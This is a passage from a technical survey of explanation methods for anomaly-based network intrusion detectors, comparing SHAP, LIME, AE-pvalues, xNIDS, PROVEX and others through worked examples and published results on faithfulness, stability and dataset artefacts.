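| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The two values sum to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. An analyst would typically see them as two bars, one slightly longer than the other.

The bars don't show whether the features interact. Alone, the time-to-live adds 0.1 and the window size adds 0.2. The other 0.5 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally, giving 0.35 and 0.45. A second detector that scores 0.1 with neither feature, 0.45 with the time-to-live, 0.55 with the window size and 0.9 with both has the same Shapley values, although its features don't interact. With an alert threshold of 0.5, losing either feature would cancel the first detector's alert, but the second detector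 would still raise its alert without the time-to-live. An analyst therefore can't determine from the bars what would have prevented the alert.

### What stands in for a missing feature

Most detectors need a number for every feature, so SHAP cannot leave one out. Instead, it fills each missing feature with values from a background set of events and averages the resulting scores. The explanation therefore depends on which background set is chosen.

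Suppose a detector's score is 0.02 for every megabyte sent, plus 0.3 if the transfer happens at night. A server sends 30 megabytes at 3 a.m. and scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Three reasonable background sets give three different explanations:

| Background set | Average size | Average score | Credit to size | Credit to night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime office traffic | 10 MB | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
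| All night traffic | 2 MB | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0 |
| This server's nightly backups | 28 MB | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0 |

Every row is correct and adds up to 0.9. The first explains why the transfer scored higher than office traffic, and the second why it scored higher than other night traffic. The third has almost nothing left to explain, because the backups set off the same alert every night. That is probably the most useful fact for triage, but it appears only in the average score, which a chart of the top features may leave out. An analyst therefore needs to know which events are in the background set, much as a reader of a LOF score needs to know the reference period.

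Filling in features separately also causes problems when they are correlated. SHAP might combine the alert's 44 packets with a background flow's 300 bytes, which is too few even for the packets' headers. The training data contains no such flow, so the detector's score for it may be arbitrary, yet that score still enters the average. *HiFi-XAI* criticises SHAP and LIME for this and proposes Shapley values that model how features depend on one another. On two public traffic data sets and five anomaly detectors, the features its method picked out influenced the score more than those picked out by SHAP or LIME.

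Takeishi's repair to PCA's reconstruction error, described earlier, took the same approach, which can give credit to features the detector never used. If packets and bytes always rose together and the detector read only bytes, knowing the packet count would be as good as knowing the bytes, so packets would receive half the credit. The analyst would learn that the packet count was informative, but not that the detector ignored it.

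### The cost, and a version for autoencoders

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every set of features. A common intrusion data set has 41 features, which make 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion, sets. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any detector, samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. With 2,000 sampled sets and 100 background events, it would still run the detector 200,000 times for one alert. Because the sampling is random, explaining the same alert again can give different values.

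An autoencoder raises an alert when it rebuilds an event badly. One way to explain the alert, used in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019), is to explain the individual features that the network rebuilt worst. For each one, the method runs Kernel SHAP on the rebuilt value to find how the other features affected it. It labels features "contributing" if they pushed the rebuilt value away from the real one and "offsetting" if they pulled it closer. An analyst gets a table with contributing features in red and offsetting ones in blue.

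The small-packet flow from the PCA section shows why this can be easier to read than a split of the error. Its standardised packet and byte counts were 1.5 and −1.5, and PCA rebuilt both as 0. With the average flow as background, the packet count raises the rebuilt byte count by 0.75, away from the real value, so the method lists the packet count as contributing to the error. The analyst learns that the flow had fewer bytes than that many packets would normally carry.

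The explanation is worse for the big-packet flow, which has packets at 0 and bytes at 3. PCA rebuilds its bytes as 1.5, which is too low, because the packet count is ordinary. In a linear model like this one, SHAP assigns zero to any feature exactly at the background average, so it shows no contribution from the packet count, even though that count is the reason for the mismatch.

Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, using an autoencoder they had built with known links between features, and it identified the correct features. Experts who monitored costs at a large car manufacturer said the explanations helped them investigate anomalies, but this trial was preliminary and outside security. The method also multiplies the computation SHAP needs, because it requires a separate run for each feature the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

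### LIME fits a simple model around one event

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It replaces the detector, near one event, with a model simple enough to read:

1. Create many altered copies of the event by changing its features at random.
2. Run each copy through the detector and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original event.
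4. Fit a linear model to the scores, penalising it for using many features.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the detector, z runs over the copies, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) grows with the complexity of g. The coefficients of g are the explanation. A positive coefficient for the number of ports contacted means that, around this event, more ports go with a higher score.

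How far "around this event" reaches can change the result completely. Suppose a detector scores a machine 0.9 if it has contacted 20 or more ports and 0.1 otherwise, and the alert concerns a machine that contacted 22. For simplicity, take five copies with equal weights:

| Ports contacted in the copies | Scores | Fitted slope per port |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 | all 0.9 | 0 |
| 12, 17, 22, 27, 32 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.048 |
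| 2, 12, 22, 32, 42 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.024 |

The detector uses only the port count, yet the narrowest neighbourhood gives that feature no importance. The slopes from the other two neighbourhoods differ by a factor of two, and neither shows that the rule has a cut-off at 20, which is what an analyst would most like to know.

The random copies also make LIME's explanations unstable. Each run draws different copies and fits a slightly different model, so features with similar coefficients can swap places in the ranking or drop out of it. Because LIME changes features independently, as SHAP usually does, some copies are flows that could not occur, and the detector scores them erratically.

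In *XNIDS*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) explained the same events repeatedly for four neural-network detectors to measure how much the explanations varied. Depending on the detector, the share of top-ranked features that appeared in every run averaged 0.42 to 0.64 for LIME and 0.47 to 0.56 for SHAP. Two analysts who opened the same alert could therefore see lists that differ in about half their entries. Fixing the random seed would give them the same list, but it would still be only one of the possible lists. Methods such as integrated gradients, which trace a score back through the network's calculations, give the same answer every time but need access to the model's internals.

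### AE-pvalues: is this error unusual for this feature?

An autoencoder already produces an error for each feature, so the cheapest explanation is to rank the features by error. The trouble is that some features are hard to rebuild even in harmless traffic. Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Alerts raised by Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, correct for this with a method called AE-pvalues, which compares each error with the errors on the same feature in benign traffic:

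p-value of feature i = (benign events with a larger error on i) / (all benign events)

Suppose a flow has an error of 0.5 on its duration and 0.1 on its window size. Durations vary a lot, and 800 of 10,000 harmless flows have a duration error above 0.5, which gives a p-value of 0.08. Only three of them have a window-size error above 0.1, which gives a p-value of 0.0003. Ranking the features by p-value instead of raw error therefore moves window size ahead of duration, and window size is where this flow differs from normal traffic.

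To test the method on anomalies with known causes, the researchers took events and added noise to one known characteristic, such as the protocol, as Lanvin and colleagues (2024) explained in a conference talk under the same title. Their detector encodes each characteristic of this kind as a row of slots, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the slot that applies and 0 elsewhere. Changing TCP to UDP therefore makes two slots wrong, with the TCP slot set to 0 and the UDP slot set to 1. A perfect explanation would rank the altered characteristic first.

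| Method | Mean rank, slot set to 0 | Mean rank, slot set to 1 | Mean rank, characteristic | Time per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-pvalues | 4.61 | 3.07 | 1.39 | 1.9 ms |
| Raw errors | 5.78 | 4.78 | 1.49 | 1.0 ms |
| SHAP | 18.96 | 7.18 | 2.15 | 28 s |
| Random order | 26.93 | 27.13 | 7.80 | not given |

AE-pvalues was the most accurate and ran more than 10,000 times as fast as SHAP. Its lead over raw errors is small for whole characteristics and larger for single slots. Some of the misses may not be real, because some characteristics are correlated. For example, a web server's status code of 200 always goes with the status message "OK", so after noise in one of them, either could be called wrong. A second scoring apparently accepted such correlated characteristics as correct. Under it, AE-pvalues had a mean rank of 1.02 and raw errors 1.07, but a random order had 1.85, so this scoring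 hardly separates good methods from bad ones.

Artificial noise also differs from an attack. In one real example from the talk, an attacker was guessing passwords on a web login page. The five top-ranked features were the browser, the operating system, the status message, the status code and the position of the request within its connection. This was the 84th request on one connection, which makes its position the most suggestive feature to a human reader, but that feature ranked fifth. The browser and operating system describe the attacker's machine and could easily differ for another attacker.

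The method was more impressive on a large set of alerts. Many supposed false alarms in the CIC-IDS2017 data had explanations that featured odd connection states. The researchers investigated and found a port scan that the data set's creators had failed to label. The researchers also propose clustering alerts by their explanations, so an analyst can handle similar ones together.

The *AE-pvalues* code, available on PyPI, takes any autoencoder, a set of normal events and the events to explain, and returns the features in order of abnormality with their p-values. The usage example passes the training data as the normal set. Fresh benign events would be safer, because autoencoders tend to reconstruct their training data better than new traffic, so comparing new events with training data can make harmless features look abnormal.

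Like the outlier probabilities in eX2 and LoOP, a p-value does not give the chance of an attack. If a detector has 80 features, a harmless flow will have on average 0.8 features with a p-value below 0.01. If the p-values are computed from 10,000 benign events, any error larger than all of theirs gets a p-value of exactly 0, so the most anomalous features can tie. P-values also don't undo the sharing of error between features. The big-packet flow has the same error on packets and bytes, and both errors have the same spread in normal traffic, so the two p-values are equal.

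### xNIDS: detectors that read sequences

All of these methods explain one event from its own features, but some detectors score each packet together with the packets before it. The 500th probe of a SYN scan looks like the start of any connection, and the detector may flag it only because of the previous 499. Altering that packet's features would barely change the score, so LIME or SHAP would reveal little about why it was flagged. Wei and colleagues estimated that for 26% to 36% of attack samples, depending on the data set, the current input alone doesn't contain enough information for a proper explanation.

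xNIDS first works out how many past inputs matter. It tries a number of them, then doubles that number if the score differs from the original by 0.01 or more and halves it if the difference is smaller. It makes at most ten such changes. Then it removes the inputs of one host at a time, and then of one protocol at a time, and checks whether the score stays about the same. In the scan, this should leave only the traffic of 10.0.0.99.

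After that, xNIDS works much like LIME. It makes altered copies of the remaining inputs, with more copies of recent ones, and fits a linear model to the detector's scores. Unlike LIME's penalty, its penalty treats related features as groups. TCP flags and TCP ports mean something only in a TCP packet, so the fit can drop them all together as well as one by one. This produces a short list of important fields, which software then converts into a firewall rule, such as one that drops all traffic from one address for 600 seconds.

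Wei and colleagues tested whether the listed features mattered by zeroing up to ten of the top ones in attack samples and tracking the detector's output. In harmless samples, they replaced these features' values with those from the nearest attack. A faster fall in output gives a smaller area under its curve, so a lower area is better. Stability is the share of top features that recurred in every run, so a higher value is better.

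| Detector | Area: LIME | Area: SHAP | Area: xNIDS | Stability: LIME | Stability: SHAP | Stability: xNIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune (autoencoders) | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| ODDS (recurrent network) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| RNN-IDS (recurrent network) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| AE-IDS (autoencoder) | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

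xNIDS did best on both measures for every detector. Some of its advantage comes from the setting, because LIME and SHAP looked only at the current input. Zeroing features can also create unnatural events, a problem that affects most tests of faithfulness.

The explanations xNIDS gave for two attacks look plausible. For a scan that tried to identify operating systems, it picked out three protocols that devices use to find each other on a local network. For a flood of web requests, it picked out the Referer field, which holds the address of the linking page and was the same in all the attackers' requests. An operator could recognise both attacks from these explanations, but only with some knowledge of how such attacks work.

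Wei and colleagues report that over 90% of explanations took under 600 milliseconds, but their plot of these times runs from 600 to 900, so it is safer to assume somewhat under a second. Writing a firewall rule took about 25 milliseconds more. Rules that blocked single flows stopped 74% of malicious traffic and 0.3% of harmless traffic while they were active. A less cautious setting raised these figures to 96% and 1.5%. When an explanation is used to block traffic rather than to advise an analyst, a wrong one can cut off a legitimate user.

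### PROVEX: detectors that read graphs of system events

Provenance graphs show which program on a machine opened a connection, which network traffic doesn't. Their nodes are processes, files and network addresses, and each edge is an event, such as a process reading a file. KAIROS, a neural network for such graphs, predicts the type of each event from the history of the two nodes involved and gives a high anomaly score to events it predicts badly. It then adds up the scores in 15-minute windows and joins suspicious windows that share nodes into one alert.

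Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, add explanations to KAIROS after the alert. For each window, their software takes the 25 events with the highest scores and the 20 or fewer most suspicious nodes, and applies three existing kinds of explainer:

- GraphMask gives each edge around an event a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to keep the anomaly score while using as few edges as possible. Combined over the window, the weights show which edges mattered overall.
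- GNNExplainer finds the edges around a single event that most influenced its score.
- VA-TGExplainer learns an average weight and a spread for each edge. If either of two edges would have been enough for the alert, a single set of weights may pick one arbitrarily, while this method can show both with medium weights.

The researchers ran the software on a simulated attack from April 2018, in which an intruder broke into a web server. KAIROS scored 10,833 of the 118,635 events above its threshold, far too many to read. GraphMask's top edges showed that the web server nginx had started a command shell (weight 0.85), which had touched a file called /tmp/lib.so (0.79) and connected to an outside address (0.72). An analyst would know without statistics that a web server should rarely start a shell.

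The paper then describes deleting edges and running the detector again. Deleting the first edge lowered the window's anomaly score by 78%, deleting the second lowered it by 52%, and deleting the third lowered it by 41%. Each deletion alone cancelled the alert. Deleting two edges with low weights changed the score by 3% and 1%. For GNNExplainer, removing the chosen edges lowered the model's probability by 0.82 on average, and keeping only those edges lowered it by 0.15. The paper defines the second measure, sufficiency, inconsistently, first as a value that should be high and then as a gap that should be low. The 0.15 is a good result under the second definition.

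These results are encouraging, but they come from one attack on one host. Dhanuka and Rastogi did not run a study with analysts, and they acknowledge that they did not measure how stable the explanations are. VA-TGExplainer computes how uncertain each edge's weight is, but the final report to the analyst leaves this out. In one window after the attack, KAIROS flagged harmless maintenance work, and the explanation highlighted the slightly unusual edges, which was faithful to the detector but made a false alarm look better founded.

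GraphMask took about 1–2 seconds per event, GNNExplainer 2–3 and VA-TGExplainer 3–5. Running all three in sequence on the 25 events in a window would take 150–250 seconds, and this attack spanned five windows. Dhanuka and Rastogi estimate tens of seconds for an explanation, but achieving that would require running work in parallel or explaining fewer events. When the graphics processor ran out of memory, one explanation took about 30 seconds.

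### What each method needs and what the analyst sees

| Method | Access to the detector | Other data | Reported time | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Scores for altered events | Background events | 28 s per event on an autoencoder | Features with shares of the score |
| LIME | Scores for altered events | Typical range of each feature | Thousands of detector runs, no time reported | Features with local weights |
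| AE-pvalues | Rebuilt value of each feature | Benign events | 1.9 ms per event | Features ranked by how unusual their errors are |
| xNIDS | Scores for altered sequences | Past inputs, and ideally the feature groups | Under about 1 s | Important packet fields and a firewall rule |
| PROVEX | The network itself | The event graph and stored node states | 1–5 s per event for each explainer | Events between named processes, files and addresses |

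The times come from different machines and detectors, so only the large differences are meaningful. On the network with 1,095 alerts a day, SHAP at 28 seconds per alert would need 8.5 hours of computing to explain a day's alerts, while AE-pvalues would need about two seconds. A SOC could reduce SHAP's computing time by explaining only the alerts that analysts open, but analysts would then wait half a minute for each explanation, a noticeable part of a five-minute triage.

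Lack of access to the model may rule out more methods than slow speed does. SHAP and LIME need no knowledge of the model's internals, but they do require sending it thousands of invented events and reading the scores, and a SOC that buys a closed product often receives only the alerts. If a detector keeps running statistics about each host, every invented event could change them, so the software must save the detector's state and restore it before each query. PROVEX stores the surroundings of each event in advance for this purpose.

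The last column matters most to the analyst. SHAP, LIME and AE-pvalues cannot distinguish the vulnerability scanner described earlier from an intruder using the same tool. If PROVEX ran on the scanning machine, it would at least name the process that generated the traffic. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework that attempts the further step of translating a list of features into terms analysts use.

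## Do these explanations describe what the detector did?

EXP-SEC attempts to translate a list of features into analysts' terms, which helps only if the list is correct. "Correct" could mean that the event is unusual in those features, or that the detector flagged the event because of them. An analyst can use ordinary logs to check whether the event is unusual, but finding out which features the detector relied on requires running the detector again.

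### Unusual features and decisive features

Suppose a flow has a byte count four standard deviations above the mean and a time-to-live of 254, which is also true of one in 50 harmless flows. Detector A gives a score of 0.9 to any flow with a time-to-live above 200 and 0.1 to all others. Detector B gives a score of 0.9 to any flow whose byte count is more than three standard deviations above the mean and 0.1 to all others. Both flag this flow.

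| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the flow | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score with an ordinary byte count | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score with a time-to-live of 64 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Feature on which the flow differs from its LOF neighbours | Bytes | Bytes |

The flow's nearest harmless neighbours also have a time-to-live of 254, because flows with other values lie much farther away. The flow therefore differs from these neighbours only in bytes. PCA and LOF use only the event and the reference flows, so each gives the same result for detector A as for detector B.

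If detector A raised the alert, the LOF evidence would lead an analyst to investigate a large transfer, although the detector never read the byte count. The transfer may still be worth checking, and a tool could reasonably list it under "unusual in this flow", but listing it under "why this alert fired" would be false.

### What the tests measure and what they miss

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers usually change the features it ranks highest and observe how the detector responds. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of this test to evaluate XSEC, a detector that produces its own explanations. The first randomises the top features and keeps the rest, which should change the verdict if the explanation is faithful. The second keeps the top features and randomises the rest, which should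 preserve the verdict. The third copies the top features into an event of another class, which should then get the original event's verdict.

Using only one version of the test can mislead. Suppose a detector scores a machine 0.9 if it has contacted 20 ports or left 50 connections incomplete, and a scanner has done both. An explanation that lists only the ports fails the removal test, because the score stays at 0.9 when the software randomises them. It passes the other test, because the score also stays at 0.9 when the software keeps only the ports. If the detector required both conditions, the same explanation would pass the removal test and fail the other one.

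A test can also favour an explanation method that works the same way as the test. In the removal test, occlusion did best, and it works by blanking out features and recording how the score changes. XSEC did best on the network intrusion data in the other two tests. All three tests can create unnatural events, as zeroing features did in the xNIDS tests.

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, used a finer measure of faithfulness. Their software picks random groups of features, replaces each group with baseline values, and compares two numbers:

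faithfulness = correlation between (sum of the group's attributions) and (fall in the detector's score)

Suppose an explanation gives bytes an attribution of 0.5, duration 0.2 and window size 0.1, and replacing each feature alone lowers the score by 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The correlation between the attributions and the drops in score is 0.996. Swapping the attributions for bytes and window size would make it −0.80. Multiplying every attribution by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, so a high value supports the ranking of the features but not the size of the bars an analyst sees.

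Complexity measures how widely an explanation spreads the credit. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total, ignoring signs, then

complexity = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the entropy of an explanation is 0 if one feature has all the credit and 2.3 if ten features share it equally. An explanation with low entropy is easier to read, but if the detector used 30 features, a short list would leave most of them out.

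Robustness measures how much the explanation changes when the event changes slightly and the verdict stays the same. Kalakoti and colleagues measured it with maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation among nearby events. A method that printed the same list for every alert would get a perfect score. A detector with a sharp threshold may also need quite different explanations for two similar events.

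A deliberate attack tests explanations more severely than nearby events do. Shreekumar and colleagues altered inputs from phishing-website data to change the explanation while preserving the verdict. The similarity between the old and new explanations, where 1 means identical in direction, was 0.13 for LIME and 0.75 for XSEC. An intruder might use such an attack to make an alert look harmless to the analyst without evading the detector.

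### Does LIME give the same answer twice?

Stability is the easiest property to test because it only requires explaining the same event again. Shreekumar and colleagues ran each method with two random seeds and counted how many of the top ten features appeared both times. On network intrusion data, the average was 4.2 for LIME and 5.3 for SHAP, close to what Wei and colleagues had measured. Methods with no random step scored ten, which shows only that their output is repeatable.

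In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene tried to improve LIME by replacing its linear model with a decision tree or a random forest. They also varied the probability distribution from which LIME draws altered copies of an event. They trained four detectors on the CIC-IDS-2018 data set and explained each event 30 times, using 5,000 altered copies each time.

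R² measures the fidelity of a LIME explanation as the share of the variation in the detector's scores that LIME's simple linear model reproduces. In one experiment with XGBoost, a detector made of many decision trees, R² was 0.047 when LIME drew its altered copies of the data from a normal distribution. LIME still produced a ranked list of features, although its model reproduced less than 5% of the variation in the scores. A tool that shows LIME explanations should therefore show R² beside them.

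With a decision tree as the simple model, R² was close to 1.0 for all four detectors under several distributions. But a tree with no size limit can memorise 5,000 copies, so this result means little if the researchers calculated R² on the same copies they used to fit the tree. A tree's importance scores also have no sign, so an analyst cannot tell from them whether a feature raised or lowered the detector's score.

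Stability also improved, although the results depended on the distribution. The researchers measured it by dividing the number of features that two top-ten lists share by the number that appear in either list. The tree model scored 0.71 for one detector with normally distributed copies, or about 8.3 shared features out of ten. It scored 0.99 for another detector with copies from a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail like much network data. The researchers explained only three events, one from each of the two most common classes and one from the rarest, so these averages may not hold for other alerts.

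### Real alerts from a university SOC

Most of these tests use public data sets, but Kalakoti and colleagues used alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) in Estonia. Suricata raised the alerts over 60 days in early 2022. A clustering algorithm grouped similar alerts and marked unusual groups as outliers, and people labelled each group important or irrelevant. The irrelevant groups included frequent scans for old vulnerabilities.

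The researchers trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences, on four fifths of a balanced sample of 20,000 groups. They tested it on the other 4,000. It classified 3,985 of these correctly and wrongly marked 14 irrelevant groups as important, a false alarm rate of 0.7%. If only one group in 100 were important, about 41% of the groups it marked as important would be false alarms.

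They then compared SHAP and LIME with two methods that need access to the network's internals. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the real input with its activity on a reference input and traces the difference back to the features. The table gives averages over 2,000 test alerts.

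| Method | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Maximum sensitivity | Complexity | Analysts' features in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.36 | 3.03 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.02 | 2.47 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.18 | 2.17 | 34% |

Monotonicity tests whether the detector's probability rises steadily as features are added in order of importance. Lower scores are better for sensitivity and complexity, and higher scores are better for the other metrics. DeepLIFT scored best on every metric except complexity, where integrated gradients was slightly better. DeepLIFT spread credit about as widely as if ten features had shared it equally, compared with 21 for LIME.

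DeepLIFT has a large lead in faithfulness, but the test may favour it because the test replaces features with baseline values and DeepLIFT also measures each feature against a reference. This similarity can't fully explain the lead, since integrated gradients also uses a baseline and came last.

The last column measures agreement with the SOC's analysts, who had named five features they considered important. On average, DeepLIFT ranked 3.4 of them in its top five. This is evidence that the network relies on features similar to those the analysts consider important, but it is a poor test of an explanation, because a faithful explanation would have scored badly if the network had relied on something the analysts thought irrelevant.

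Kalakoti and colleagues also calculated the share of total credit that went to the analysts' features. DeepLIFT's average was 0.78, but with a standard deviation of 25, which is impossible for a share between 0 and 1. These figures are unreliable because the formula adds positive and negative attributions together, so the total can be close to zero and the ratio very large.

Most of the analysts' features are themselves outlier measures. One records whether the clustering algorithm labeled a group an outlier, and two others measure how closely the group resembles other groups. An explanation that ranks the clustering label first may be faithful to the LSTM, but the analyst would still need to find out why the clustering algorithm labeled the group an outlier.

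### Attention and SHAP on the same traffic

Some neural networks produce what looks like an explanation as they work. A transformer compares every item in a sequence with every other and gives each pair a weight, called attention. In *Intrinsic and Post-Hoc Explainability for Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Denzel, Stadelmann and colleagues tested whether attention picks out the same features as SHAP.

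The Anomaly Transformer detector was trained on a corrected version of the CIC-IDS-2017 data, with 114 features per flow and windows of 20 flows. The network computes two sets of weights for each flow, one that always favours neighbouring flows and one that it learns from the data. Normal flows tend to fit patterns across the whole window, while anomalies relate mostly to their neighbours, so an anomaly's two sets of weights look alike. A flow's anomaly score is its reconstruction error multiplied by a factor that grows as the two sets become more similar. The detector reached an F1 of 0.97.

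The researchers then ran a version of Kernel SHAP adapted to sequences of flows. It hides blocks of consecutive flows, one feature across the whole window, or one feature over a short stretch, and substitutes harmless traffic. Attention and SHAP both highlighted the flows where the attack occurred, but their lists of features had "minimal overlap". Attention ranked features such as the rate of packets sent highly, while SHAP ranked the variation in the gaps between packets, the counts of SYN flags and the total payload highly.

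Denzel and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method measures. SHAP shows which features raised the anomaly score compared with harmless traffic, and attention shows which parts of the input the network weighted most. They recommend using attention for timing and SHAP for features.

The formula behind the attention ranking gives a stronger reason to prefer SHAP for features. It multiplies each feature's value by the attention weights and adds up the results over the window:

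importance of feature f at flow t = Σᵢ (attention from t to flow i) × (value of f in flow i)

Suppose the network puts 0.8 of its attention on the current flow and 0.2 on the previous one. If the packet rate is 5 standard deviations in the current flow and 2 in the previous one, its score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. A payload of 0.5 in both flows scores 0.5. Because the attention weights are the same for every feature, the ranking depends only on which features had large values in the flows the network attended to. It therefore shows which features were unusual more than which ones led to the detector's decision.

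Denzel and colleagues compared the methods on a few representative windows and left measuring faithfulness and stability to future work. The study therefore shows that the two lists can differ, but not how often they do or which better predicts the detector's behaviour.

### When explanations disagree

Two explanations can differ without either being wrong. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, give an example with a formula that anyone can read. It predicts an attack from the traffic density T, between 0 and 10, and the recent history of attacks H, between 0 and 1:

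score = 0.9 × (1 if T is above 7, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × H

T is the more important feature if importance means the size of the coefficient, but H is more important if it means how much the score responds to a slight change, because a slight change in T affects the score only when T is right at 7. An analyst looking at a T of 9 and an H of 0.5 would probably want to know how much the score falls when each feature is lowered by a larger amount. Lowering T to 4 cuts the score from 0.95 to 0.05, while setting H to 0 cuts it only to 0.90.

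The same experiment can settle many disagreements between explanations of real detectors. If SHAP lists SYN flags and attention lists the packet rate, the software can replace each with an ordinary value, then replace both, and show the new scores. If only one replacement cancels the alert, the analyst should investigate that feature first. If the alert disappears only when both are replaced, each feature was enough to raise it and both lists are right. If the score hardly moves even then, the analyst should set both lists aside and work from the event itself. Few analysts could run these checks by hand during a five-minute triage, so the tool would have to run them.

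An analyst who has no access to the detector can still rule out some causes of disagreement between SHAP and LIME. If LIME gives a different list when run again, sampling noise may explain the disagreement. Features such as packet count and packet rate often describe the same behaviour, so the analyst can count them as one. Whichever method listed the behaviour, the logs can show whether it took place and who was responsible. Agreement between SHAP and LIME is weaker support than it seems, since both usually alter features independently and may have the same error.

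Subasi and colleagues tested whether feature lists carry over from one setting to another. They took the top three features from various methods and detectors, trained a new decision tree on only those three, and counted the list as transferable if the tree's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) reached 0.95. MCC runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores 0. One of five lists met this threshold on traffic from a 5G test network, and four of 11 met it on a set of flood attacks. These results show that lists vary a lot in how much they reveal about the data, but not which lists were faithful to the detector. A detector may use 20 features, and a perfectly accurate list of its top three may not be enough to train another.

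### A faithful explanation of a bad detector

Detector A, which uses only the time-to-live, resembles a documented case. The UNSW-NB15 data set dates from 2015 and comes from a test network in Australia. In *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021) ranked its features with three statistical methods, and a feature based on time-to-live came first every time. A detector trained on one of these features did almost as well as one trained on all 38, and a random forest did even better with one than with all 38. They could think of no plausible reason why this would happen on a real network. They compared the feature to a "hidden label", blamed the design of the test network, and advised removing all three time-to-live features.

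Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, explain this quirk. Operating systems start the time-to-live counter at a fixed value, commonly 64 for Linux, 128 for Windows and 255 for some network equipment, and each hop subtracts one. The value on arrival therefore indicates the type of sender and its distance. Different machines generated the harmless and malicious traffic in UNSW-NB15, so a detector can appear to recognise attacks by learning which machine sent a flow. Sample attack records in FKIE-CAD's *unsw nb15*, an entry in a German research institute's catalogue of data sets, have a time-to-live of 254, the value left from 255 after one hop.

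Shreekumar and colleagues' network data, which is in a similar format, shows the same pattern. Most harmless flows had a minimum time-to-live of 31, while malicious flows typically had higher values, such as 254. XSEC ranked this feature among its top three for both correctly classified flows in the case study and for two misclassified ones, a malicious flow with a value of 31 and a harmless flow with a value of 254. The explanations for the misclassified flows were probably faithful, but they show what went wrong only to a reader who knows that time-to-live does not indicate intent. A triage analyst might take "time-to-live 254" as technical evidence and feel more confident in a false alarm.

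The researchers cite the lower rankings that LIME and SHAP gave the feature, between 8th and 31st, as evidence in XSEC's favour. But LIME and SHAP were explaining a different neural network, which may have relied on the feature less. Also, ranking a feature highly because it separates the classes in the data doesn't prove that the detector relied on it.

Removing the time-to-live feature may not solve the problem. Atif and Ali trained XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 traffic, removing more suspect features each time, then tested it on the same data set and on CIC-IDS-2018, which comes from a different network.

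| Features removed | F1, same data set | F1, other network | Attacks missed, other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 0.997 | 0.05 | 97% |
| Also packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Also server TCP flags and TCP window sizes | 0.997 | 0.81 | 13% |

Testing on the same data set did not reveal that two of these detectors were useless elsewhere. The flow used earlier to illustrate a local explanation, which scores 0.93 because of its time-to-live and window size, would depend on two of these suspect features. If the test set was half attacks, as the paper's sampling method implies, the best version's F1 of 0.81 with 13% of attacks missed means that it flagged about 27% of harmless flows. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the researchers used results from the second network to choose which features to remove.

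Other features cause similar problems. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues found that the destination port alone could separate attacks from harmless traffic with 70% to 100% accuracy in ten data sets, including UNSW-NB15. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists mislabelled records, simulation artefacts and a lack of diversity among UNSW-NB15's other problems.

Faithful explanations are more useful here to the people who build detectors. A global explanation that ranks time-to-live first gives them reason to check how the traffic was generated. None of the faithfulness tests described above would prompt that check, because randomising the time-to-live would change the verdict, as the explanation predicts.

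### Starting with a decision tree

Subasi and colleagues argue that researchers should avoid most of these difficulties by starting with decision trees, which need no separate explanation. Their evidence is that trees are accurate enough. They compared a tree with a linear model and a small neural network on the two data sets from their transfer test:

| Detector | MCC, 5G traffic | MCC, flood attacks |
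|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Linear model | 0.982 | 0.944 |
| Neural network | 0.999 | 0.985 |

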